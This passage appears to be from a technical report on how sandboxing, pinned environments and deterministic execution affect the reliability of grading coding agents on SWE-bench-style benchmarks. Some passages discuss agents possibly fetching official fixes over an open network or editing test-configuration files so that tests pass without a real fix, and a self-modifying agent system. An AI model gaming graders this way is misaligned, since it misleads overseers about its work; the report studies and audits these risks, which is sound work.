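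Nix still has to download the source code, and it does so in a special kind of build called a "fixed-output derivation". Nix's *Advanced Attributes* explains that this build may use the network because its author has declared the hash of the result in advance. If the server supplies a different file, the hashes don't match and the build fails. Environment drift therefore causes an error instead of silently changing what the tests run against.

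A sandboxed Nix build can still read the system's random number device, the clock and, on Linux, information about running processes. Access to the clock is how build dates got into some of the mismatched packages that Malka and colleagues found. Nix can also run builds without the sandbox, though its manual discourages this.

Bazel's sandbox is looser. For each step of a build, Bazel creates a working directory that contains only the declared inputs, so a compiler that looks for a file by its relative path won't find an undeclared one. But the step can still read files elsewhere on the machine. According to Bazel's page on sandboxing, "Processes can freely access all files on the file system." On Linux, the full sandbox prevents a step from changing files elsewhere, and blocking the network is optional.

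The full sandbox also needs Linux features that Docker normally blocks inside containers. If they are missing, Bazel by default switches without warning to a simpler sandbox, or to none. Since agent graders usually run in Docker, a team could easily believe its builds are sealed when they aren't. Requesting the full sandbox by name makes Bazel stop with an error instead of switching.

Bazel can keep a compiler running between steps to save time, but Tweag's *How to keep a Bazel project hermetic?* (2022) points out that these long-lived processes run outside the sandbox unless the user turns on a separate setting. The compiler itself may also be undeclared. *Hermetic, but at what cost?* (2024), a practitioner's account, notes that Bazel's default tools ultimately use the programs, libraries and headers installed on the machine.

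Such leaks are common in real projects. In *On Build Hermeticity in Bazel-based Build Systems*, Zheng, Adams and Hassan recorded 150 million file operations during the builds of 70 open-source projects that use Bazel, and studied 2,439 non-hermetic dependency packages, about 35 per project.

An undeclared input can make two machines produce different results, and it can also leave a build out of date. Bazel saves the result of each step and reuses it until a declared input changes. If a tool reads an undeclared file and that file changes, Bazel reuses the old result. A check on an agent's patch could then test a partly out-of-date program, and every rerun would give the same verdict until someone cleared the stored results.

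### Sealed builds that still differ

A hermetic build need not be reproducible. The script in the previous section that writes the current time at the top of a file could run in a perfect sandbox with every input declared, and its output would still change every second. VirtusLab's *Hermeticity & Sandboxing* distinguishes unrecorded inputs, which a sandbox can reveal, from unstable output, which is a separate failure.

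A build can also pass a reproducibility test without being hermetic. For example, a build that downloads an unpinned file gives identical output for as long as the file stays the same.

Builds can also match by luck. *Verified vs. Verifiable Reproducible Builds* (Wheeler, 2025) quotes Vagrant Cascadian of the Reproducible Builds project, who had seen real software with a two-element list in random order, which looks reproducible about half the time. Five builds of such a program would all match about once in 16 attempts.

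SLSA, a standard for protecting software from tampering before it reaches users, originally called for hermetic and reproducible builds but now requires neither. The *Requirements* in SLSA's first draft made hermetic builds compulsory at the highest level, SLSA 4. Developers had to declare all steps, sources and dependencies in advance, using references that could never point to anything else, and run the build without network access. Reproducibility was "best effort", and a project that couldn't achieve it had to explain why.

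SLSA's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives digital signing as one acceptable reason for a build not to be repeatable, since a signature changes the file's hash. The level required a claim that the build could be repeated, but did not require anyone to repeat it. The standard's developers decided against requiring independent rebuilds, partly because owners of closed-source software would have to show their code to several outside parties or pay for several build systems of their own. They also warned that rebuilders who all use the same software may share a vulnerability, so one attack could compromise them all. Repeated test runs on the same faulty machine have the same problem.

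Version 1.0 postponed hermetic builds because SLSA's developers expected the definition to change. The build levels in the current version, 1.2, stop at 3 and cover how securely a platform builds software and documents the process. SLSA's *Future directions* lists hermetic and reproducible builds among the requirements that "may or may not" return in a fourth build level, but a working draft of the same page doesn't mention that level. Version 1.2 has an optional label for software that two or more independently operated platforms have reproduced, which is stronger evidence than the old claim. But a high SLSA build level alone no longer shows that a build ran without the network.

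### One test with three outside dependencies

Tests need the same treatment as builds, but they have more inputs that nobody wrote down. Meta (2022) notes in a post about its testing tools that a test's result also depends on the thread schedule, random numbers and replies from the network, though a programmer may think of it as a function of the explicit input alone.

Suppose a shop's website has this code and test:

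```python
from datetime import date
from urllib.request import urlopen

SALE_ENDS = date(2027, 1, 31)

def sale_items(url):
    if date.today() > SALE_ENDS:
        return []
    names = urlopen(url).read().decode().split()
    return list(set(names))  # removes duplicates

def test_sale_items():
    url = "https://shop.example/sale.txt"
    assert sale_items(url) == ["lamp", "chair"]
```

The test fails if the website is down or its list of items changes. It fails every day from 1 February 2027. Because Python randomises the order of a set of strings each time it starts, the test also fails in about half of all runs even when everything else is fine. Five runs on one afternoon would have about a 94% chance of exposing the set-order problem, but they would not reveal that the test will stop working in February.

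| Measure | Web address | Clock | Set order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the container image | Still varies | Still varies | Still varies |
| Block the network | Fails every time | Still varies | Still varies |
| Serve a stored copy of the page locally | Fixed | Still varies | Still varies |
| Set the date to 15 January 2027 | Still varies | Fixed | Still varies |
| Set Python's hash seed | Still varies | Still varies | Fixed for one version of Python |
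| Sort the items | Still varies | Still varies | Fixed |

Blocking the network on its own makes matters worse here, because the test then fails every time, even when the code is correct. The test also needs a local stand-in, such as a small web server inside the container that returns a stored copy of the page.

Fixing the hash seed is the quickest way to deal with the set order, but it has a similar weakness. One seed always puts the lamp first and another always puts the chair first, so the choice of seed decides the verdict. If the order matters to customers, the code has a real bug, and a lucky seed would hide it. Sorting the items fixes both the code and the test:

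```python
def sale_items(url, today):
    if today > SALE_ENDS:
        return []
    names = urlopen(url).read().decode().split()
    return sorted(set(names))

def test_sale_items(local_server):
    url = local_server + "/sale.txt"
    items = sale_items(url, date(2027, 1, 15))
    assert items == ["chair", "lamp"]
```

Here `local_server` is the address of the stand-in. Each run should also start in a fresh container, so a file or database entry left by one test can't affect the next. The repaired test no longer checks whether the shop's real page exists or still has the same format.

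### Storing everything a test needs

A benchmark may use thousands of old tests, too many to rewrite by hand. Its builders can instead save each test's whole environment and discard the tests that don't work offline.

*GitBug-Actions* (Saavedra, Silva and Monperrus, 2023) presents a tool that collects bug fixes whose tests can be repeated offline. It takes the testing instructions that a project's developers wrote for GitHub's own service and runs them in a local container with the network on. It then saves the container, including everything the tests downloaded, and reruns the tests five times with the network off. The tool keeps a bug only if all five runs give exactly the same results. In a trial on projects written in Go, 33 bug fixes reached this stage and 21 were kept. Of the rest, six had flaky tests and six didn't work offline.

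The same researchers then used the tool to build a larger collection, described in *GitBug-Java* (Silva, Saavedra and Monperrus, 2024). They started with 348 candidate fixes, all from 2023, but could not save an environment for seven of them, in some cases because a dependency had disappeared between finding the fix and trying to save its environment. Another 100 were flaky or failed offline, and 13 more were dropped because of Docker errors. After the researchers discarded candidates that weren't bug fixes, 199 remained. The stored environments average 412.3 MiB, so the collection takes up about 80 GiB.

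Saavedra and colleagues wrote that they had designed the bugs to be "executable for eternity". Stored libraries make that far more plausible than it was for Bugs.jar, but five reruns can easily miss a flaky test. A test that fails 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of failing at least once in five runs, and the median bug in GitBug-Java comes with 497 tests. The reruns for the whole Java collection also took less than 12 hours. A test like the one for the shop's sale, if it used a local copy of the page and a sorted list, would therefore have passed all five and broken later.

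The remaining projects may not be typical software either, because a benchmark built this way tends to favor projects that are easy to seal. Of 66,042 Java projects that met the search criteria, the tool could run the tests of only 1,363. One project, the vehicle-tracking program Traccar, supplied 81 of the final 199 bugs.

### What a pinned container leaves free

A pinned image fixes the files in a container but not the machine the container runs on. The container uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which decides when each thread runs. The clock keeps advancing, and other jobs compete for the processor. A slow machine can turn a rare failure into a frequent one. These uncontrolled conditions help explain why some of Google's tests were flaky even though most were hermetic.

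Processors differ too, and *Reproducible Containers* (Navarro Leija, Shiptoski and colleagues, 2020) points out that programs inside Docker can detect many details of the host's processor and kernel. A program may then choose different code for a newer chip. Certain forms of an instruction that converts decimal numbers to whole numbers even have officially unpredictable results across processor generations. Builds can also depend on the processor. *Variations in the build environment*, from Reproducible Builds, describes how the Linux component systemd detected the type of processor it was being built on and recorded it in its output.

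### Making the whole run deterministic

Navarro Leija and colleagues built DetTrace to remove most of this remaining variation without changing the programs. It intercepts the requests that a program makes to the operating system and substitutes repeatable answers:

- When a program asks for the time, DetTrace returns a value based on how many times the program has asked before.
- Random numbers come from a generator with a fixed seed.
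- Threads within a process run one at a time.
- Every machine appears to have the same simple processor with a single core.

In the shop example, DetTrace would fix the date and the set order, since Python gets its random seed from the operating system. It would not fix the web request, because programs inside the container can't use the outside network.

The team used DetTrace to build 12,130 Debian packages reproducibly. Because DetTrace intercepts every request, programs that make more requests slow down more. The average overhead was 3.49× for these builds but under 2% for a bioinformatics program that mostly calculated. Test suites probably vary just as widely, since some mainly calculate and others constantly open files and start programs.

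DetTrace can't prevent every difference between runs. A run that exhausts the disk will crash, so infrastructure errors can still change a verdict. DetTrace also can't intercept the TSX family of processor instructions, whose outcome depends on the timing of events elsewhere in the machine. It reports these instructions as unavailable, but a hostile program could ignore that and use them.

A deterministic clock can also make a verdict repeatable without making it right. The earlier example test sleeps for one second and then checks how long the sleep lasted. Under DetTrace, the measured time depends on a count of requests, so the test would always give the same verdict, whether or not the program's timing was correct.

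Meta developed DetTrace's ideas further in Hermit, which it released as open source in 2022. Meta guarantees that a program under Hermit executes identically on every run, provided it doesn't use an external network. It reported that more than 90% of the test programs it had tried ran deterministically. Meta's announcement doesn't include a figure for how much Hermit slows programs down.

Hermit can also deliberately vary the thread schedule, which is the order in which threads run, such as AABBA for two threads A and B. A single fixed schedule could hide a race condition, since a patch that crashes once in 20 ordinary runs might pass every time. Hermit tries many schedules, each produced by a numbered seed, until it has one that passes and one that fails. It takes the most similar passing and failing schedules and repeatedly tests one halfway between them, until the only difference is the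 order of two neighbouring events. It then reports where in the code those events occurred, which helps show, as repeated runs alone do not, whether an occasional failure comes from a bug in the patch or from a badly written test.

Hermit has proved hard to use outside Meta. A commenter on GitHub says that it depends on processor performance counters, which many virtual machines don't provide, and that it won't work in Docker. A reply refers to the project's "sleep" status.

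The debugger rr instead lets a program run with ordinary, unpredictable inputs and records them so that a developer can replay exactly the same execution later. This suits a failure that appears once in 1,000 runs, because one recording is enough to study it. A recording can't be used to grade another patch, though, because the changed code may make requests whose results weren't recorded. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017), the developers' report on rr, calls rr's fast method of intercepting requests "a large maintenance burden" and says that it can't be protected from malicious programs, but rr needed the method to meet its performance targets.

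A program and the services it talks to can also run together inside one deterministic virtual machine, which makes the messages between them repeatable. The testing company Antithesis does this with several containers at once, according to the FreeBSD Foundation. Timing is difficult because a computer's clock regularly interrupts whatever is running so that the kernel can switch threads, and each interrupt has to arrive at a precise point in the program for the run to be faithful and repeatable. Brink (2026) tried the easier method of waiting for the next convenient stopping point, and the interrupts came up to about 0.2 seconds late in the virtual machine's own time. Nothing visibly went wrong, but Brink warns that such imprecision could cause tests to miss bugs.

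### What sealing costs

Ordinary sandboxing adds little running time. According to Bazel's documentation, sandboxed builds on Linux are rarely more than a few percent slower, though the sandbox disables any private cache that a compiler keeps. Most of the burden is labour, because someone has to find each undeclared tool and library, replace live services with stand-ins, and update all the hashes when the project moves to a new version.

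Sealing can also cause false rejections. GitBug-Actions saves each environment after running the developers' fix, so the container holds everything that fix needs. An agent might solve the same problem correctly with a library that the container lacks, and an offline grader would reject its patch every time. Letting the agent declare new dependencies, which a trusted program would fetch and store before grading, would avoid this but complicate the grader.

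A test result from a sealed environment applies only to that environment. A patch that passes with libraries stored in 2023 may fail with the versions that users install today, and a stand-in keeps returning its stored reply after the real service has changed. The plugin that passed against a mock client and then hung in the real program is an example. Running the tests a second time against current libraries and live services would catch some of these problems. If the second run doesn't count towards the verdict on a patch, an outage or a new library release can't cause a correct patch to be rejected.

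## Replays of recorded agent results

Most of the evidence so far concerns code that people wrote. Agents' work allows a more direct test, because researchers and benchmark makers have published large collections of agents' patches with the verdict each received. Anyone can grade those patches again and see whether the verdicts change.

### Lucky passes on SWE-bench Lite

The 2024 paper *Large Language Monkeys* measured how many problems a model could solve when given many attempts at each. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct attempted every problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 SWE-bench problems that each need changes to only one file, 250 times. A problem counted as solved if any of the 250 patches passed. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250.

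Counting this way gives wrong patches many chances to pass by luck. When the researchers graded the same patches repeatedly, they found 34 problems (11.3%) whose tests sometimes passed and sometimes failed on the same patch. For 30 of the 34, this happened even with the reference patch. Twenty-five of the problems came from Django.

In some cases the model's patch was at fault. Two problems involved Python's unordered sets. The reference patches order the items explicitly and pass reliably. Some of the model's patches don't, so they pass only when the items come out in the order the tests expect. A benchmark maker who screened tasks by rerunning only the reference patch would keep both problems and then accept some patches that passed by chance.

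For the 34 problems, the researchers ran the tests 11 times on each patch and took a majority vote. This works well against wrong patches that rarely pass. Suppose that all 250 patches for a problem are wrong and that each passes one run in ten. With a single run per patch, at least one would almost certainly pass, but the chance that any would pass a majority of 11 runs is only about 7%. The vote doesn't help against wrong patches that pass half the time, as a patch might if its output depends on the order of an unsorted set of two items. If the model wrote five such patches, the chance of accepting at least one would be 97%.

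The study's main conclusion did not depend on the 34 flaky problems. The share of solved problems rose in much the same way when the researchers left them all out.

### Regrading the Darwin Gödel Machine

Ding and colleagues asked in October 2026 whether unreliable verdicts would change a decision based on them. They studied the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a system in which a coding agent repeatedly modifies its own code.

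DGM keeps an archive of agent versions. In each round it picks a parent from the archive and usually shows a reasoning model the parent's log from one task. The model proposes an improvement, a coding agent implements it, and DGM tests the resulting child on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. According to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), the chance that DGM picks a given parent is proportional to:

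σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

Here s is the parent's score, c is the number of children it already has, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A version with no children that has solved five of ten tasks gets a weight of 0.5. If it had failed one of those five, its weight would be 0.27. A single unstable verdict can therefore nearly halve a version's weight when DGM has tested it on only a few tasks.

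The released archive holds 6,006 verdicts for 245 agent versions on 200 tasks. Besides the full system, it covers two cut-down variants. In one, the original agent makes all the modifications, so there is no self-improvement. The other always modifies the latest working version, so there is no wider exploration. Ding and colleagues tested whether two results would survive regrading:

- **The best version.** The winner had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87.
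- **The ranking of the three variants.** The best version of the full system had solved 100 of 200 tasks (50%), compared with 23 of 59 (39%) without self-improvement and 14 of 60 (23%) without exploration.

They selected the 15 versions that mattered most for these results, which gave them 1,929 evaluations, each of one version's patch for one task. They ran each evaluation six times, three with four processor cores and three with a quarter of one core. Every run used a new container without network access. They set their rules in advance and predicted that neither result would change.

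Only two of the 1,929 evaluations gave mixed verdicts across the three runs at normal speed, both for the same task from the documentation tool Sphinx. They were also the only evaluations whose majority verdict changed on the slow processor. These data are consistent with unstable verdicts in up to 0.33% of evaluations if the evaluations are independent, or in up to 2.35% of tasks if the tasks are the independent units. Three runs mainly detect verdicts that change fairly often.

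Disagreement with the archive was more common. In 23 evaluations (1.19%), all six new verdicts contradicted the recorded one.

| Task | Evaluations | Archive | New runs | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One from Astropy | 7 | Fail | Pass | A change to the list of required tests |
| Two from Sphinx | 9 | Pass | Fail | Tests that need a web address, which the replay could not reach |
| One from Django | 7 | Fail | Pass | Unknown |

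In the Astropy case, the verdict can change even if the patch and the software stay the same. In August 2026 the maintainers of one copy of SWE-bench Verified removed a test from the task's pass-to-pass list, but the copy that DGM's code loads still includes it. Two people who downloaded the task from different places could therefore grade the same old log and reach opposite verdicts.

The Sphinx disagreements come from the replay, which lacked the network connection that DGM's original runs had. Without it, a test that fetches a web page had to fail. These nine patches got consistent verdicts under each set of conditions, so calling them unstable would be a mistake.

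Neither of DGM's two results changed. The unstable verdicts narrowed the winner's lead by at most one task, from 13 to 12, and reversing that lead would have taken 13 changed verdicts. Reversing the order of the top two variants would have taken seven. There were 23 disagreements, but 22 involved versions of the full system, none involved the second-place variant, and the gains and losses cancelled out for both the winner and the runner-up. The ranking held partly because the margins were wide and partly because of where the disagreements occurred. Two systems separated by one or two tasks might well have swapped places.

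This is decent evidence that DGM's final comparisons were sound, but it doesn't show whether unreliable verdicts affected the search that led to them. A different verdict earlier in the search could have led DGM to choose another parent, whose descendants were never created and so can't be regraded. Ding and colleagues also could not reconstruct the early selections. DGM's released code requires four successes on the first ten tasks before it tests a version further, but 38 of the 89 surviving descendants have fewer than four on record.

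### One Django task on two machines

One of the researchers then repeated all 11,574 runs on a second machine, and 99.49% of the verdicts agreed with those of the corresponding runs on the first. The majority verdict at normal speed differed between the machines for ten evaluations, seven of which were of the patches for django-10097, the Django task in the table.

Those seven patches passed all 42 of their runs on the first machine and failed all 42 on the second, with database errors that matched those in the archive. So only the second machine reproduced the original record.

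Ding and colleagues did not find the cause. The recorded code versions, patch hashes and exit codes matched on both machines, but the researchers did not inspect the first machine's logs and runtime environment for this comparison. They also could not say which verdict was correct. The database errors seem more likely to come from a fault in the environment than from seven separate bad patches, but that is a guess.

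If the machine determines the verdict, the 84 runs amount to only about two observations. The difference between machines could also distort comparisons between agents. If a company graded one agent on the first machine and a competitor on the second, the first agent could win this task even if both submitted the same patch.

Before reading the new verdicts, the team set two conditions for calling the replay reproduced: the majority verdict could change in at most 1% of evaluations, and all 23 disagreements with the archive had to recur. The replay on the second machine met the first condition but not the second, though DGM's two results still held.

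### What rebuilt images changed

The replay used pinned images from September 2025. SWE-bench's maintainers have since rebuilt the images for all 200 tasks, so Ding and colleagues ran every evaluation three more times on the second machine with the rebuilt images. The majority verdict changed for 16 of the 1,929 evaluations (0.83%): eight from Astropy, seven from Django and one from Sphinx. Again, neither of DGM's results changed.

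The eight Astropy patches failed every run with the pinned images and passed every run with the rebuilt ones. According to the images' documentation, the pinned set used version 7.4.0 of the test program pytest and the rebuilt set used 7.1.2. Logs from the pinned images also show errors in the test suite. The researchers didn't swap pytest alone, so they can't be sure that the version change caused the different results.

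If it was, the pinned images preserved a fault. The archive presumably recorded these patches as rejected too, since they were not among the 23 disagreements. Anyone who reran them in the pinned images would have seen them rejected every time, although they pass in a working environment.

The team also looked for logs in which the tests might have crashed before finishing. One set of rules flagged 189 of the 1,929 evaluations (9.8%), and a stricter set flagged 150 (7.8%). These are not counts of false rejections, because the broader rules flagged some suites that had finished, including 15 evaluations that the archive recorded as passes, and neither set flagged the Django database errors. Still, the results suggest that a fair number of recorded failures should be checked before they are attributed to the agent.

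Updating the grader disrupted the verdicts less, although version 5.0.2 of SWE-bench could not at first read any of DGM's 6,006 old logs. It requires markers around the test output that older versions did not write. Once the researchers added the markers, the new grader's pass or fail verdicts all matched the old grader's. The researchers counted 709 logs as failures because the new grader found no usable test results in them.

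The last check covered patches that edit the files controlling how tests run, since such an edit could make tests pass without fixing anything. Of the 6,006 archived patches, 1,291 edited these files, but in 1,203 of those the only such edits matched version changes that the grading software itself inserts during set-up. The team removed the edits from 59 accepted patches and ran each patch once. Fifty-three still passed. The other six failed, but they had also failed on both machines with the edits in place. These results give no new evidence that the edits caused the original passes, though running each patch in a selected group only once can't rule it out.

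### Why 11.3% and 2 in 1,929 are not comparable

The two figures from these studies count different things, so they don't show that agent grading became about a hundred times more reliable between 2024 and 2026.

*Large Language Monkeys* counted a problem as flaky if repeated grading gave mixed verdicts on at least one patch. Ding and colleagues counted individual patches that gave mixed verdicts in three runs. Counting tasks instead of patches raises their figure from 0.1% to 0.5% (one in 200), which removes some of the gap between the two studies but leaves most of it.

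| | *Large Language Monkeys* | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 300 from SWE-bench Lite | 200 from SWE-bench Verified |
| Patches available per task | 250 | About ten on average |
| Unit counted | Problems | Patches |
| Result | 34 flaky problems | Two unstable patches, for one task |
| Environment | The 2024 grading set-up | Images from September 2025, without a network |

More patches per task give more chances to find one that behaves unpredictably, like those with the unsorted sets. The choice of tasks also matters, and OpenAI's screening of SWE-bench Verified may have removed some unstable ones.

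The mix of projects probably doesn't explain the gap. Django supplied 25 of the 34 flaky problems in the earlier study and 1,399 of the 1,929 evaluations in the later one, yet neither of the two unstable evaluations came from Django. Differences in the tasks, the images or the machines must account for much of the gap, but the studies don't show which. A direct comparison would require grading the same patches for the same tasks in the old and new environments.

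### Grading SWE-Bench Pro without a network

People also change environments on purpose. An open network connection can let an agent fetch the official fix, and the original version of SWE-Bench Pro's grader has an option to turn the network off. Any grader without network access may reject a correct patch that needs a download.

Ding and colleagues measured this danger using patches that the official grader had accepted. They drew 312 patches for 120 tasks from published runs of several agents, taking up to four per task. They then ran each patch three times under each of three conditions:

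- **Baseline.** The container had no network, but a local store supplied any modules (Go's term for packaged libraries) that the patch's tests requested. This imitated a grader with a network connection.
- **Offline.** The container had no network and no additional modules.
- **Restored.** The container had no network, but the researchers added the modules that this particular patch needed.

A patch counted as lost if it passed every baseline run, failed every offline run with a network error in the log, and passed every restored run. The restored runs help separate a missing module from other reasons for failure. The task also had to work offline, meaning that the reference patch passed every offline run and an empty patch failed every one. Of the 120 tasks, 113 met this requirement.

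The researchers could evaluate 281 patches, and offline grading lost none of them. But only the 59 Go patches could have revealed a problem, because the local store supplied only Go modules. The three conditions were identical for the other 222 patches, which were for tasks in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. By the zero-failure formula, the result is consistent with a loss rate of up to 4.95% for Go patches, so it does not rule out a 3% risk to them.

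The result is more informative about large effects. The team set out to test whether offline grading would lose at least 3% of all the patches, including those it couldn't affect. Without the study's weighting, reaching 3% would have required losing nine of the 59 Go patches, or about 15%. An effect that large now seems unlikely for patches like those tested.

Another 13 Go patches dropped out of the study because of problems with the task or with reproducing the original pass. If offline grading would have rejected all of them, the upper limit on the loss rate would rise from 4.95% to 27.17%. This assumption is pessimistic, but patches that depend on unusual downloads may be especially likely to drop out.

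Few of the remaining patches were unstable, and none gave mixed verdicts in the offline or restored runs. This is partly because Deng and colleagues had already screened the benchmark for flaky tests, and a patch was included in the final count only if it had passed three baseline runs.

The results were less reassuring for officially rejected patches, which the team included as a control, one for each of 112 tasks. Nine of these (8%) passed every run under all three conditions. The original grader may have rejected them because of flaky tests or an infrastructure error, or the replay may have differed from the original run. The researchers were looking for lost passes and did not investigate these reversed failures, which may be the study's best leads on false rejections.

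### An inconclusive extension

To get more evidence about Go, the team ran the same procedure on the remaining 63 Go tasks in the benchmark that were eligible for sampling. They applied a stricter rule this time, so a single failed offline run counted as a rejection.

Two of the 146 patches each failed one of their three offline runs. Both were for Teleport, a program that controls access to servers, and both failed runs crashed in the same part of its code. But the reference patch for one of the two tasks crashed the same way in one of its three baseline runs, when it had all the modules it needed.

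That single failure made the extension inconclusive, because the rules required the reference patch to pass every baseline run and the team declined to drop the task or try again after seeing the result. The crash can evidently happen without offline grading. It might still be more common offline, but the study has too few runs to tell.

The offline option also failed more obviously in the extension, where it rejected the reference patch itself on four tasks. One task in the main study had a similar problem, bringing the total to five of the 91 Go tasks examined. Neither study counted these tasks as losses because they were ineligible. But if someone switched the option on for the whole benchmark, any agent that wrote the same fix as the original developers would fail those five tasks.

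### A cache that fits only the reference patch

One remedy is to store whatever the reference patch needs before turning off the network. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training coding agents that packages test dependencies in each task's image. The agent's entire reward is the verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. For some SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the system also builds a cache of Go modules from the reference patch's list of dependencies. Its documentation warns that if a correct fix needs a different version of a module, that version can't be downloaded.

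Ding and colleagues tested whether this happens with real patches. They reconstructed the cache for 11 Go tasks, chosen because the reference patch changed the project's list of modules. Offline grading rejected the reference patch on eight of the tasks without a cache but accepted it on all 11 with the cache, which meets the usual standard for validating a grader.

The researchers then tried 15 agent-written patches that the official grader had accepted for seven of these tasks. The cache rejected six of them in all three runs, but each of the six passed all three runs once the researchers added the modules it needed.

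On one task from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, patches from three models each used a version of a common library that the reference patch did not use. Go could not find that version in the cache, so the program failed to build. The grader then returned the same verdict it would for broken code.

The researchers chose tasks where this was likely, so six in 15 can't be taken as an estimate of how often it happens. In the extension, the same kind of cache rejected none of nine accepted patches on four tasks. But the six cases show that a grader can pass its reference patch on every task and still reject good alternatives.

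The error could also affect the rewards used in training. An agent would get a reward of 1 for choosing the same library version as the original developers and 0 for choosing another that works equally well. Du and colleagues exclude attempts that fail because of infrastructure problems, but a missing module could easily be mistaken for an ordinary build failure. Ding and colleagues did not train any agents, so it is unknown whether this would noticeably change an agent's behaviour.

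Supplying each patch's own modules after submission recovered all six patches. It could also allow cheating, because a later release of the project being repaired might contain the fix, so the researchers refused to supply the project's own module. They had also required that adding modules never lead the grader to accept an officially rejected patch that fails under both other conditions. One Python patch broke this rule by passing one of its three restored runs. No modules had been added for it, so flakiness is the likely explanation, but there is still no clean demonstration that supplying modules keeps bad patches out.

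### SWE-Bench Pro V2 remains untested

All these results apply to the original SWE-Bench Pro. Version 2, which Dan and colleagues describe, came out on 22 September 2026 and is now the default. It has new images and a different grader. The network stays on during grading because 32 of the 642 tasks need it, so there is no option to replay results offline.

The new version checks its verdicts more thoroughly by grading each patch in a fresh container as well as in the one the agent used. If the two verdicts disagree, it grades the patch in two more fresh containers and takes the majority verdict from the three fresh containers. This guards against changes the agent left in its container, but not against a fault that all the fresh containers share.

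Version 2's reference patches all pass, including one for a Flipt task whose reference patch had failed under every condition in Ding and colleagues' replay. The replay had no network access, so that may have caused the failure. The two Teleport tasks that crashed are also in version 2, and nobody has replayed them there.

Some of the findings may carry over to version 2. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) compared the old and new images for 71 tasks and found that each pair had the same system, Python and Go packages. If someone took version 2 offline with a cache based on the reference patches, it would probably reject some good alternatives too. But the comparison also found three Flipt tasks with rewritten reference patches and new tests that the old reference patches fail, so old verdicts on those tasks may not hold for version 2. The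 rewritten patches are hard to reconcile with Dan and colleagues' statement that they changed no reference solution.

### Four lessons for auditors

Ding and colleagues advise people who audit graders to start by choosing cases that the change under study can affect. Their own random sampling produced 222 patches for which the network made no difference. They also advise counting the affected tasks before starting. Even if all 91 Go tasks had been usable and free of losses, the upper limit on the share of affected tasks would have been 3.24%, so this benchmark could not have ruled out a 3% risk at that confidence level.

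Auditors should also decide in advance how to handle intermittent crashes. One option is to run the reference patch many times under normal conditions and exclude any task on which it ever fails. The results then apply only to the remaining tasks, and which tasks remain may depend on the day of the runs. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) screened the tests of Consul, a networking program, in this way. Three runs during a bad period identified 225 flaky tests, while ten runs during a calmer one identified 120. Under constant conditions, ten runs should have found more flaky tests than three. The researchers eventually excluded Consul altogether.

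The third lesson is to check that a replay matches the original before interpreting its verdicts. DGM had removed changes to test files from each patch before grading it, so running the stored patches unchanged would have tested different code. Comparing file sizes and checksums revealed this mismatch, which regrading the old logs could not have done because regrading doesn't apply a patch. Regrading did reveal the altered list of Astropy tests, which the comparison missed.

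Skipping this step can ruin a replay. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes a home-made grader for SWE-bench tasks that rejected the reference patch on 23 of 50 tasks, every time. In nine of these tasks, the grader ran pytest on Django or SymPy, which officially use other test programs. In another seven, automatically generated test names no longer matched the recorded ones. The Consul researchers had a similar problem with tests whose names included temporary port numbers or random seeds, so identical code seemed to lose some tests and gain others on each run. Matching the tests by the stable part of their names changed 1,051 results. A replay can go wrong even with the right patches, tests and names, as happened with django-10097, so Ding and colleagues also recommend reporting the runtime environment.

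Finally, they recommend testing an offline grader on several accepted patches for each task as well as on the reference patch. Public leaderboards already supply such patches, so the method mainly requires computing time. But it inherits the original grader's mistakes. OpenAI judged about 30% of the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks to be broken, and some accepted patches may be wrong. When a new grader rejects one of them, someone has to read the patch and the log to find out which grader is wrong.

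## Experiments that run the same agent repeatedly

Other experiments repeat the agent's whole attempt instead of regrading a stored patch. They measure how often an agent succeeds, not whether any one patch was correct. Most benchmark scores come from a single attempt per task, so luck affects them more than their reported precision suggests.

### Ten runs of SWE-bench Verified

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 agent set-ups ten times each on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Each set-up combined one of three open models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview or Devstral-2), one of two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools and pass back the results) and one of two temperatures used for that model. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token (a word or part of a word). At temperature 0,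 it always picks the most probable token.

When each set-up was run ten times without changes, its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The widest gap, from 60.6% to 66.6%, came from Devstral-2 at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature to 0 didn't make scores more consistent. In all six pairings of model and scaffold, the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average, was at least as high at temperature 0 as at the recommended temperature. With the simpler scaffold, DeepSWE-preview also did much worse at temperature 0, solving 20.4% of tasks compared with 31.4% at its recommended temperature.

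The gap between the best and worst of ten runs exaggerates how much two runs typically differ. The standard deviation is a better guide, and its median across the set-ups was 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, two single runs of the same agent would differ by at least two points about 35% of the time and by at least three points about 16% of the time. A two-point lead based on one run each is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better.

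Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs each agent would need for a reliable comparison. Their numbers match the standard formula for comparing two averages, where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the improvement to detect:

runs per agent = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs two runs to detect a five-point improvement, nine for two points and 36 for one point. These counts account only for random variation between runs. More runs on the same 500 tasks can't show whether the improvement would hold on other tasks.

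Each new patch also went through its own grading, so flaky tests may have caused some of the variation. They probably caused little of it, since only two of the 1,929 patches that Ding and colleagues regraded got mixed verdicts at normal speed, though those patches came from different agents. Current agents should vary less on this benchmark because they solve far more of it. If attempts are independent, an agent that solves 95% of 500 tasks can't have a standard deviation above about one point. But the leading agents' scores tend to be closer together, so a one-point spread can still change their order.

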